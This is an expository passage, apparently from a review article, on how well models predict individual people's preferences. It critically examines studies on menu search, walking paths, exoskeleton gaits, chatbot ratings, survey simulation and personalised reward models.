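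### Searching menus and walking indoors

People's behaviour can also differ for reasons other than taste. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) models how 21 people looked for an item in an eight-item menu. The model simulates a user who looks from item to item until they select the target or decide that it isn't there. Approximate Bayesian computation fits such a simulator by running it with many parameter values and finding those that produce data most like the real data.

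The model's best fit to everyone's data gave the simulated user a 69 per cent chance of remembering the whole menu at first glance and a 93 per cent chance of taking in an item next to the one being looked at. The two probabilities were then estimated separately for five of the 11 people with enough data, two whose completion times were close to the group average and three whose times were far from it. The estimates ranged from 54 to 76 per cent for memory and from 87 to 96 per cent for neighbouring items.

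The group model tended to make larger errors for people further from the average, partly because of the study's design. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues chose people by how far their completion times were from the average, and measured error as the difference between each person's predicted and actual averages. A model that reproduces the group's average time must be wrong about someone whose average time is very different.

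Individual models did better for most people, reducing at least three of the four measured errors (in completion time and number of items looked at, with and without the target in the menu). The exception was the person furthest from the average, who looked at 3.1 items before deciding that the target was missing, compared with 1.9 for the group, and may have been unusually careful. The individual model could adjust only memory and the use of neighbouring items, so it could not represent that kind of caution.

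Kangasrääsiö and colleagues didn't hold anyone out. They fitted the group model to data that included the five people's, and they judged each individual model on the observations used to fit it. The study illustrates how an average can misdescribe individuals, but it doesn't measure accuracy on new people or new observations.

#### A small gap for new walkers

Burns, Khanum and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information*, held people out of training and found only a small gap. Nine people wore camera glasses while doing everyday tasks in university buildings, such as opening a fridge. A model predicted each wearer's path over the next five seconds from their current movement, surroundings and gaze direction. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths.

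Burns and colleagues trained one model on data from all nine people and nine more models that each left out one person. They tested every model on recordings of a standard set of four tasks that all nine people had done in the same place. None of these recordings were in any training set, so the place was equally new to both kinds of model, and the comparison isolates the effect of leaving out the person.

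| Type of movement | Person in training data | Person left out |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walking | 0.29 m | 0.32 m |
| Turning | 0.84 m | 0.85 m |
| Speeding up | 0.95 m | 0.98 m |
| Slowing down | 0.67 m | 0.76 m |
| All movement | 0.61 m | 0.64 m |

Leaving the tested person out of the training data raised the median error by three centimetres, or about 5 per cent. Some of this increase may come from having less training data rather than from missing that person's habits, since removing one person removes about a ninth of the data. The largest increase, nine centimetres, was for slowing down.

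The gap is so small partly because walls, furniture and the location of the fridge limit how much people's routes can differ. Eight of the nine people took the same route through the standard tasks, and their paths differed from the average path by only 17 centimetres. The model's input also includes the wearer's current speed, so it can account for a slow walker without earlier recordings of that person. The fNIRS models had no comparable information, because a few seconds of blood-flow data don't show what a particular person's response to failure looks like.

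The result may not apply to a wider population. All nine participants were women, with an average age of 24.6. If a tenth of people moved in ways the model couldn't predict, a random sample of nine would include none of them 39 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues took the median of all the test cases together, so the figures don't show whether the error rose by a similar amount for everyone or by a lot for one person.

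### Exoskeleton wearers with opposite preferences

Research on exoskeletons, wearable machines that help people move, comes closer to preference modelling because wearers compare settings directly. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) asked six able-bodied volunteers to try 30 gaits in a powered leg exoskeleton. The gaits differed in six respects, including step length and duration. Volunteers said whether they preferred each gait to the one before, and could suggest changes.

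An algorithm used these answers to predict which gait each person would like best. Each volunteer then compared that gait with four random ones, without knowing that this part was a test. The volunteers preferred the predicted favourite in 20 of 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one three times out of four, and one only once.

Tucker and colleagues next looked for a rule that would predict these test choices for everyone. Their model scored gaits by a weighted sum of four physical measures, including how fast the body moved and how far the swinging foot was from its target. They fitted the weights to five people's data and predicted the sixth person's choices. They also tried two simpler rules, one favouring dynamic stability, where the walker tips forward into each step, and one favouring static stability, where the walker's weight stays over the feet.

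| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the other five | 75% | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 69% |
| Weights fitted to all six | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 75% | 62.5% | 100% | 77% |
| Dynamic stability | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Static stability | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 65% |

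The rule fitted to the other five people correctly predicted only 12.5 per cent of person 5's choices, while the static rule predicted all of them. Someone whose taste was the opposite of the majority's would produce this pattern. Including person 5 in the training data raised the fitted rule's accuracy for that person to 62.5 per cent. That increase accounts for the whole difference between the first two means, because the changes for persons 2 and 6 cancel out. The second mean may be too high, because the rule was tested on choices it had been fitted to.

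The evidence for two clear types of wearer is weaker than Tucker and colleagues suggest. The dynamic rule was right only half the time for person 3 and 37.5 per cent of the time for person 6, although they write that it captures the preferences of five of the six people. Averaged over all six, the static rule did slightly better.

Each person also made very few test choices. The procedure provides four, but the scores are in steps of 12.5 percentage points, which would normally require eight. If each person had made eight independent choices and the fitted rule had a true accuracy of 69 per cent for everyone, it would score 12.5 per cent or less for at least one of the six people about 1 per cent of the time. But the choices weren't independent, because every comparison included the person's predicted favourite gait, so a rule that badly misjudged that gait could get nearly all of the comparisons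 wrong.

The same test choices give a rough estimate of the personalisation gain. The algorithm that learned from each person's own answers was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the rule fitted to other people, a gain of about 15 points before rounding. The standard error is 19 points, because the gain was 87.5 points for person 5 and minus 50 for person 4. An experiment with six people can suggest that opposite preferences exist but can't show how common they are. If one of the six has the opposite taste, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the population with that taste runs from less than 1 per cent to 64 per cent.

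#### When sharing data makes predictions worse

Collecting more choices from each wearer takes time and effort, so it would help to reuse choices made under other conditions. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tested this by reusing each person's own choices. Six people tried an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds, and six tried an elbow exoskeleton with different loads and amounts of prior exercise. Three of the nine participants tried both.

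Baek and colleagues compared fitting a separate preference model for each condition with fitting a model that shares a person's choices across conditions, giving more weight to similar conditions. In simulations where preferences changed smoothly across conditions, sharing raised the correlation between estimated and true preferences by 0.122, averaged over different amounts of data. When preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing lowered the correlation by 0.123, an effect the researchers call negative transfer.

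With real wearers, sharing helped most when there was little data. After five settings per condition, sharing raised the correlation with preferences estimated from all of a person's data from 0.644 to 0.720 for the ankle and from 0.476 to 0.526 for the elbow. After 20 settings per condition, it lowered the elbow correlation by 0.016.

That small loss may not mean the predictions got worse. The full-data estimates came from separate models for each condition, fitted to 26 settings, so a separate model fitted to 20 of them had a built-in advantage. On choices outside the training data, sharing still gave better predictions than separate models, so the harm is clear only in the simulations.

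Similarly, pooling choices from different people can make up for a lack of data about a new person, but it can make predictions worse if that person's preferences are unrelated or opposite to the others'. Baek and colleagues fitted each model to a single wearer's data, so their results don't show which effect is larger. They cite work in which data from experienced wearers sped up the search for settings that suited beginners.

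## Rating and survey data on people the model has not seen

The exoskeleton experiment had only six wearers. Studies of chatbot ratings and survey answers cover thousands of people, so they estimate a model's average accuracy on new people much more precisely. But most collect only a few answers from each person, which makes it hard to tell which people the model predicts badly.

### HUMAINE and the 66 per cent limit

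Prolific, the company whose platform supplied PRISM's participants, runs an ongoing comparison of chatbots called HUMAINE. Its report *The State of HUMAINE* covers data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people in the UK and US, who compared 51 language models. The data include 50,769 decisive votes, in which the participant picked an overall winner instead of calling a tie.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method as used in an earlier round. Participants choose a topic and talk to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns, sending both the same messages. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety, and choose an overall winner or a tie.

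Prolific tried to predict the winner from the conversation alone. Its predictors used features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. Accuracy levelled off at about 66 per cent and was the same for raters held out of training. A predictor based on sentence embeddings, which mainly represent what a text is about, reached only 59 per cent.

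The matching figures show that the predictors don't rely on having seen a rater before, but are weaker evidence that people share the same tastes. Participants cast only about two decisive votes each on average, and the predictors worked from features of the conversation, so they could learn very little about any individual. Opposite tastes also don't necessarily make predictions less accurate for unseen people than for seen ones, as in the earlier example of two equal camps.

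Prolific tried several ways to raise the figure. A language model that read both responses and predicted the winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when it had the rater's explanations of earlier choices. Models that sorted raters into hidden groups didn't help. Prolific also had a language model explain some of the choices and turned its explanations into features, but these features lowered accuracy by 1.4 points when scored without knowledge of the winner.

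Prolific concludes from these failures that people largely agree on which response is better when they pick a winner. The data can't test this directly, because participants judged only their own conversations and no two people judged the same pair. The data also contained little history for each person. In the run that Prolific used to study how people judge, only 2,386 raters had made five or more comparisons, whereas Higashi's models of taste in faces and art had at least 20 ratings from each new person.

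#### Why the figure isn't higher

The measured features are only weakly related to the outcome. The strongest one Prolific lists is how well a response achieved the user's goal. Being one standard deviation ahead on this feature multiplies a response's odds of winning by 1.49, which raises an even chance to 60 per cent. After adjusting for which models are better overall, the factor is 1.28, which raises an even chance to 56 per cent. More flattering responses also win slightly more often, but longer ones do not.

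The 66 per cent figure also depends on which pairs of models were compared. In the earlier round, an algorithm chose the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain. This ranks models efficiently but fills the dataset with close contests. Prolific reports that prediction is easy when there is a clear winner, so if the later data came from the same algorithm, random pairs would probably give a higher figure.

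Prolific suggests another explanation, which doesn't hold up because it equates a share of variance with a share of correct predictions. A statistical analysis found that a single factor, roughly an overall impression of which model was better, accounts for 65 per cent of the variance in participants' five ratings. Prolific treats this as a natural ceiling on accuracy and thinks the match with 66 per cent is probably not a coincidence. But the two percentages are on different scales, since guessing would account for 0 per cent of the variance and still get 50 per cent of predictions right. If the factor and a rating both follow bell curves, a factor that accounts for 65 per cent of the rating's variance would predict its direction about 80 per cent of the time.

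Prolific says it can't tell whether the other 34 per cent is a real signal that its predictors miss or people's own inconsistency. It had not yet run a test–retest study, in which the same people judge the same pairs twice, so the noise ceiling is unknown. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells access to participants and a limit on automatic prediction gives clients a reason to keep paying for human judgements. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* advertises its participant pool alongside HUMAINE, and the company offers clients studies of personalisation.

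#### Picking a winner at all

A rater's history was more useful for predicting whether they would call a tie. Prolific measured these predictions with AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen tie a higher tie score than a randomly chosen decisive vote. Adding the rater's history raised AUC from 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5, to between 0.65 and 0.70.

People also tended to repeat the same pattern of separate ratings when they chose an overall winner. In about 42 per cent of decisive votes, nearly all the separate ratings favoured the winner. In 41 per cent, only some did and the rest were ties, and in 17 per cent at least one rating favoured the loser. Prolific split these patterns into finer ones and found that someone who had shown one of the finer patterns was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. This may reflect what people value, but it could also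 come from how they fill in forms, such as clicking the same side on every question.

A preference model trained only on decisive votes can't learn how often a person sees no difference between two options. It may predict the winner equally well for someone who usually has a clear preference and someone who often doesn't.

### How demographics can shift rankings

In Prolific's detailed results, age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1 per cent of the variation in how much participants wrote in optional comments, which Prolific uses as a measure of engagement. Its headline claim describes this as about 1 per cent of how people judge. For the patterns of judgement, Prolific reports a Cramér's V of about 0.05, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Neither figure measures how well demographics predict which response a person picks.

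Yet the ranking of models changes noticeably between groups. Petrova and colleagues ranked 28 models overall and within each group. The two ranks differed by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

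Both results can be true because a small difference in win rate can move a model several places in a ranking. Suppose ten models have overall win rates one point apart, from 46 to 55 per cent. The model at 50 per cent wins 53.5 per cent of its contests among older people and 46.5 per cent among younger people, while the others do equally well in both groups. That model moves up three places among older people and down three among younger people. But knowing that a person is older only raises the predicted chance that they vote for it from 50 to 53.5 per cent. If the two groups are the same size, age accounts for half a per cent of the variance in votes on that model.

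A difference that is negligible for one person can also be easy to detect in a group. With about 400 votes on the model from each age group, the seven-point difference in this example would be twice its standard error. A developer could use that difference when choosing a chatbot for older users, but it would help little in predicting which of two responses a particular 70-year-old will prefer.

### General quality in a personalised benchmark

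HUMAINE's predictors had to estimate what people generally like. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test meant to require information about the individual, but reward models could often pass it without that information.

The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that the user wants the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that avoided it. In the main test, a reward model must score the first answer higher without any information about the user.

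Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, scored 72 per cent on arts and 76 per cent on the other two subjects. Other models scored lower, the weakest at about chance. Ma and colleagues, who give the best scores as 70 to 75 per cent, attribute them to an overlap between personal rubrics and what most people want. In their example, a user's rubric asks for advice on communicating with a supervisor. A reward model trained on general preferences already gives a higher score to an answer that suggests a constructive conversation, whoever the user is.

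Their human ratings also suggest a simpler reason. Annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average for answers that followed the rubric and for those that avoided it.

| Quality rated | Arts: followed / avoided | Lifestyle: followed / avoided | Society: followed / avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94 / 4.55 | 4.96 / 4.66 | 4.99 / 4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.99 / 4.53 | 4.97 / 4.63 | 4.98 / 4.50 |
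| Helpfulness | 4.89 / 4.39 | 4.95 / 4.55 | 4.97 / 4.30 |
| Fit with personal rubric | 4.84 / 1.46 | 4.88 / 1.44 | 4.93 / 1.49 |

The answers that avoided the personal rubric were worse on every measure in every subject, although Ma and colleagues describe the answers as equally good apart from the rubric. A gap of half a point in helpfulness could mean that the answer avoiding the rubric was a full point worse in half the pairs. A reward model that picked the better answer in those pairs and chose at random in the rest would be right 75 per cent of the time without any information about the user.

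Style may also reveal some of the right answers. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or measures such as sentence length, picked the right answer 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style isn't a reliable shortcut, although on arts questions style alone is about as accurate as GPT-5.1, at 65 per cent. Two facts support their view. The classifiers had trained on other pairs from the benchmark, and rewriting all the answers in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than about two points.

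When Gemini 3 Flash had the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 98 and 99 per cent. Ma and colleagues treat the gap of more than 20 points as the part of preference that is personal. It is an upper limit on what a personalised model could gain, because the rubric describes what the user wants from that particular question, and Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the answers from it. Users never chose between the answers. A model that has only a user's past questions must predict the rubric. Adding those questions directly to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. When a separate model first turned them into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and in many cases passed its original level.

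It is also uncertain whether higher benchmark scores lead to better chatbots. Ma and colleagues trained a small language model with each of six reward models and compared the ranking of the resulting chatbots with the reward models' benchmark ranking. The rank correlation was 0.37, below the roughly 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best chatbot.

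### The average answer as a baseline

Researchers also use language models to predict how particular people will answer surveys. They give the model a persona, a description of the person that may include demographics, personality scores and earlier answers, and prompt it to answer as that person would. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether these predictions contain any information beyond the average answer to each question.

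Suppose the average answers to three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, are 80, 50 and 20. Anna answers 85, 40 and 25, and Ben answers 75, 60 and 15. On every question, they differ from the average in opposite directions. If a model predicts 80, 50 and 20 for both of them, its predictions correlate at 0.96 with each person's answers. The model appears to predict both people very well, even though it predicts no difference between them.

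The item mean is the average answer to a question. Predicting it for everyone gives a baseline score that uses no information about the individual. If a model scores lower than this, its predictions may still reflect something about the person, but the score can't be evidence of that. Ahn and colleagues used grouped k-fold validation with five groups, so a person's own answer never entered the average used to predict it.

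They applied this baseline to predictions from four datasets. Twin-2K-500 is a survey in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions, and the Megastudy is a set of later studies with participants from the same pool. ANES is a political survey, and SocSci210 combines 210 social science experiments. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so the two figures in each row are comparable only with each other.

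| Dataset | Language model | Item mean | Individual variation captured by the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean predicted best in all four. Ahn and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each of 1,567 Megastudy participants who had answered at least ten questions. The average correlation with a person's answers was 0.350 for the language model's predictions and 0.415 for the average answer of everyone else.

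The last column of the table measures only how well a model predicts the way each person's answers differ from the average. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders. A model that predicts the item mean for everyone scores zero. The language model scored 4.4 per cent in the Megastudy, and this fell to almost zero when they swapped predictions between participants, which shows that it did use the persona. The item mean still predicted answers better, because the language model's errors in predicting the average answers outweighed the small gain from personal information.

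A claim about predicting individuals needs a comparison with this baseline, because a model can score high just by predicting people's average answer. The baseline uses real people's answers to the same question, which is arguably an unfair advantage when a language model is meant to replace a survey that nobody has run. Ahn and colleagues cite a study that left out a similar baseline for this reason.

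The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about how well a model predicts individual people. Twin-2K-500 compared the language model's accuracy with how accurately participants reproduced their own answers when asked again. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, the model reached 89 per cent of that level, but predicting the average answer to each item for everyone reached 93 per cent.

#### How much more there was to predict

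Some of the differences between people are stable, despite the item mean's success as a predictor. Twin-2K-500 repeated some questions about four weeks later, and 61 per cent of the variation around the item means was stable between the two occasions. The language model captured 5.3 per cent of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable share.

Most of the stable variation came from each person's reactions to particular questions, which accounted for 55 per cent of the variation around the item means. A tendency to give higher answers to everything accounted for 6 per cent. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. A general description of a person won't reveal such tastes unless it mentions something related.

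A simple statistical model, ridge regression, did better than the language model when both used the same background records. Ridge regression is a form of linear regression that limits the size of its coefficients. For each question, it learned from other participants how the records related to the answers. On people left out of its training data, it captured 9 per cent of the individual variation in the Megastudy and 15 per cent in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language model. Patterns learned from other people can therefore help predict how a new person will differ from the average, provided the model has information about that person and other people's answers to the question.

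The same test applies to preference models. For a choice between two responses, the equivalent of the item mean is the response that most other raters picked. Researchers can calculate this for the Community Alignment prompts that many people answered, but generally not for PRISM or HUMAINE. On those two datasets, they have to use a pooled reward model in place of the majority choice, and a personalised model could beat the pooled model by better predicting what most people like.

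### Accuracy for each person

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in publishing how accuracy varies from person to person. The researchers interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules on what may be built where), and kept 54 of more than 120 participants after quality checks. Each language model read part of a person's interview and predicted other answers from the same person. None of the models had trained on the participants.

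In one task, the model predicted whether the person thought a factor, such as more reliable technology, would raise or lower support for a policy. In the other, it predicted what the person's opinion and reasons would be after new information, such as learning that camera footage would be kept for only two days. A prediction in the second task counted as correct if it was within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale, so random guessing was right 43 per cent of the time.

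The table shows results for the second task. "Overall" is the average over answers, and the middle half excludes the quarter of people with the lowest accuracy and the quarter with the highest.

| System | Overall | Median person | Middle half of people | Lowest and highest person | People below random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 65% | 57–79% | 33–91% | 3 of 54 |
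| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 69% | 54–76% | 28–93% | 5 of 54 |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 65% | 56–75% | 27–89% | 3 of 54 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 62% | 49–75% | 26–92% | 5 of 54 |
| Qwen-max | 59% | 60% | 44–71% | 23–92% | 13 of 54 |
| Five retrieved interview answers only | 52% | 51% | 39–66% | 17–90% | 17 of 54 |

The stronger systems each did worse than random guessing for between three and six people. Sampling noise can't easily explain this. Each person had about 26 answers to predict, so if Llama's true accuracy were 68 per cent for everyone, its measured accuracy for one person would have a standard error of about nine points. Its accuracy would then be expected to fall below 43 per cent for fewer than one of the 54 people, but it did so for five. Subtracting the noise from the spread in accuracy across the middle half of people leaves a standard deviation of roughly 13 points. This is probably too high,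 because some people had fewer answers than others and several answers concerned the same piece of new information.

The spread may reflect how readily people change their minds rather than how unusual their opinions are. Li and colleagues found that the models tended to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly judged whether an answer would change only 49 per cent of the time, although when it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89 per cent of the time. Someone who readily changes their mind would therefore be hard to predict even if their views were common.

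Results for individuals are much less reliable on the first task. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, but there were only about seven questions per person. Li and colleagues ran each system five times and pooled the results, which gives about 33 predictions per person. The repeated runs reduce randomness in the model's output, but they don't add new answers from the person.

Li and colleagues also invited people back after 14 days. The 13 whose data they used gave the same answers as before 85 per cent of the time on the first task and 86 per cent on the second. The second figure is well above any model's average on that task. Thirteen people are too few to tell whether the people the models predicted badly were also inconsistent.

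#### Where only averages are available

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used language models in place of human respondents. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. All six averaged the results, and none compared them with the item mean.

The Megastudy's analysis gives an indirect measure of the spread. Differences between people accounted for 5 per cent of the variance in the size of the language model's errors, and differences between questions accounted for about 10 per cent. The other 85 per cent depended on the combination of person and question or on chance. Few participants were therefore consistently hard to predict. In *HugAgent*, by contrast, each person's answers concerned at most three related topics, so one misunderstanding could affect many answers.

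Researchers who calculate accuracy for each person don't always report how much it varies between people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), for example, tests a personalised reward model on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts. It defines accuracy for each user, averages it over users, and repeats the experiment with 20 different splits into seen and unseen people. The standard deviation it reports is between the 20 averages. If individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points and each average covered 100 people, the choice of people would give the averages a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. A small reported figure would therefore be almost no evidence of how much accuracy varies between individuals.

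In other datasets, individual accuracies would mean little even if researchers published them. Personalized RewardBench has one question per user, so a model's accuracy for each user is either 0 or 100 per cent. In HUMAINE, the accuracy for a rater with five decisive votes would have a standard error of 21 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues score each user's held-out choices separately and calculate how much the personal terms add for that user, which gives a distribution of gains as well as an average.

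### Demographics in place of personal history

Many datasets record people's age, gender or education but few of their earlier choices. If demographics predicted preferences well, developers could adapt a model to a new person without collecting calibration data.

In the Megastudy, the language model captured 0.1 per cent of the variation around the item means when given an empty persona. Demographics raised this to 2.2 per cent, and the full record of earlier survey answers and tests raised it to 4.4 per cent. If the stable share of this variation is 61 per cent, as in Twin-2K-500, the model with demographics captured less than a twentieth of what it could have predicted.

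Demographics were even worse predictors in *HugAgent*. Given only a person's background, GPT-4o was right 58 per cent of the time on the first task and 40 per cent on the second. Always giving the most common answer was more accurate on both tasks, at 66 and 58 per cent. With the interview, GPT-4o reached 75 and 63 per cent.

Research on how people label text, for example as offensive or not, is more divided. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual annotators' labels and tested them on annotators both in and outside the training data. It found that demographics had little influence, and cites similar work in which attitudes related to the task mattered more. An earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model one attribute at a time, such as age group, and found that it did no better than a model without demographics or one with randomly shuffled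 groups.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It reports that attributes contribute substantially to predicting how annotators differ when several are combined instead of used one at a time. This is plausible, since the effect of age on someone's judgements may depend on their country or education.

But a combination of attributes can also identify a person. Five attributes with four categories each give 1,024 combinations. If these were equally common, about 61 per cent of people in a group of 500 would have a combination that no one else in the group had. A model tested on people it has already seen could then identify them, as in record-wise validation. *Beyond Demographics* notes that several studies reporting a benefit from demographics never compared them with a label that only identifies the rater. Testing on held-out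 raters prevents this, so any remaining benefit must come from patterns that carry over between people.

Information about a person is most useful when it relates to the question. In Twin-2K-500, by predicting people's individual reactions, the language model captured 13.4 per cent of the variation around the item means on ten questions about government policies, but only 0.4 per cent on 29 others. Stable individual reactions were about equally important in both sets.

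## Do personalised reward models predict a person better?

Personalised reward models use a person's earlier choices between chatbot answers, which should predict their next choice better than their age or education does. Researchers mostly test these models offline, against choices people have already made. In these tests, personalisation improves predictions a great deal for simulated people, but by a few points at most for real ones.

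### Shared features and personal weights

Many personalised reward models share one basic design, which Barreto and colleagues call a reward-feature model. It scores a response using features that are the same for everyone and weights that belong to one person:

r_h(x, y) = w_1 φ_1(x, y) + w_2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_d φ_d(x, y),

where φ_1 to φ_d are the features of response y to prompt x, and w_1 to w_d are the weights of person h. A positive weight means that the person likes a feature, and a negative weight means that they dislike it.

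Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth. Response A has 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, while response B has 0.3 and 0.8. Someone with weights of 2 for detail and 1 for warmth gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 65 per cent chance that they pick A. Someone with weights of −1 and 2 gives A a score of −0.5 and B a score of 1.3, so their predicted chance of picking A is 14 per cent.

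Developers build and use such a model in four steps:

1. They collect comparisons labelled by rater, then fit the features and every rater's weights together, using the standard loss with r_h in place of the pooled score. Nobody names the features in advance. The model learns whichever ones help to predict the raters' choices.
2. They ask a new person to make a few choices.
3. They freeze the features and look for the weights that make those choices most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima for the search to get stuck in.
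4. They score new responses with the person's weights.

In their main comparisons, Barreto and colleagues used a language model with two billion parameters and 32 features, so fitting the model to a new person meant estimating only 32 numbers.

#### Variations on the design

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), by Bose and colleagues, uses a pretrained reward model, without changing it, to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. LoRe's features are weighted sums of those numbers. Each person's weights on these features must be zero or more and add up to one. With a single feature, everyone's weight is therefore 1 and everyone gets the same prediction. To represent people with opposite tastes, LoRe needs a second feature that is the reverse of the first. Eldagla and colleagues tested this with simulated users who disagreed strongly. LoRe was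 right 51 per cent of the time with one feature and 89 per cent with two, while a model that allowed negative weights reached 89 per cent with one.

PAL represents each person as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. In an earlier version that Barreto and colleagues describe, each prototype is a point representing an ideal response, and people prefer whichever response is closer to their own ideal. A mixture of these points always lies between them, so the model can't represent someone whose ideal lies beyond the prototypes.

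Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, also learns a good starting point for each new person's weights. During training, it repeatedly treats one user as if they were new. It uses a tenth of that user's training data to move the weights one small step from the shared starting point, and tests the result on the other nine tenths. It then adjusts the starting point and the features so that the same small step would have worked better.

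The method also gives more weight to users it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss by σ((loss − τ) / 0.5), where τ is the median loss in the current batch. The multiplier is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the median and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it. Some of the extra weight may therefore go to users who choose too inconsistently for any model to predict well.

### Large gains with simulated people

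Barreto and colleagues used simulated people in their main experiments. They took 60,829 pairs of chatbot responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property and always picked the response with the higher total score, so there were 2¹³, or 8,192, possible people.

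In the standard set-up, 60 simulated raters labelled the training pairs, and each had a 70 per cent chance of liking any given property. The personalised model was given only their choices and had to learn useful features from them. Barreto and colleagues tested it on 500 new simulated people. A pooled model was right 62.6 per cent of the time for the same people.

| Choices from the new person | Accuracy of personalised model |
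|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The personalised model was worse than the pooled one when it had five or fewer choices to learn from, because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes could explain so few choices. With ten choices, it was eight points better.

Barreto and colleagues also trained a model on pooled data and then refitted only its final layer to each new person. With ten choices, this version scored 62.9 per cent, almost the same as the pooled model's score. They conclude that a model trained without rater labels doesn't learn the features that distinguish people. But this version required estimating 1,024 weights for each person instead of 32, so a lack of data could also explain the result.

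The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of a person's choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suggest that both relied on their own standard for a good answer, which has little to do with the number of adverbs in the answer.

The simulation favours personalisation in three ways. The simulated people never contradict themselves, so the noise ceiling is 100 per cent. Their tastes are weighted sums of features, which is the form the model assumes. They also disagree about whether an answer is good far more than real people usually do.

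#### Reward models in place of people

A second experiment was somewhat less artificial because it used published reward models as the raters. Eight judged UltraFeedback pairs and ten judged pairs from another dataset, PersonalLLM. In each round, Barreto and colleagues left out one reward model, trained on the choices of the others and used 50 of the left-out model's choices for calibration. This is leave-one-subject-out validation with reward models as the subjects. The personalised model matched or significantly beat the pooled one in most rounds.

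The choice of pairs limited the pooled model's accuracy. Barreto and colleagues discarded every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority. With eight reward models as raters, the remaining pairs split five to three or four to four, so a model that predicts the same choice for everyone can be right at most 62.5 per cent of the time on average. With ten raters, the limit is 70 per cent. The experiment shows that the design can use disagreement when there is plenty of it, but not how often it would help on ordinary data.

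Each reward model already averages over many people, and Barreto and colleagues expected personalisation to have a larger advantage with real individuals. Tests on real choices have so far not supported that expectation.

### Meta Reward Modeling on real users

*One Adapts to Any* reports tests on real choices from two datasets. The first is PRISM, with 1,287 users who had at least six conversations. In the second, 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, judging about 3,750 pairs each.

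The researchers split each dataset's users into two equal groups, seen and unseen, and split each user's data into a training half and a test half. They trained on the seen users' training halves and used the unseen users' training halves only for calibration. On the Reddit summaries, they used 100 training pairs from each seen user and 50 calibration pairs from each unseen user. The table gives averages over the 20 random splits.

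| Model | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Pooled model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |
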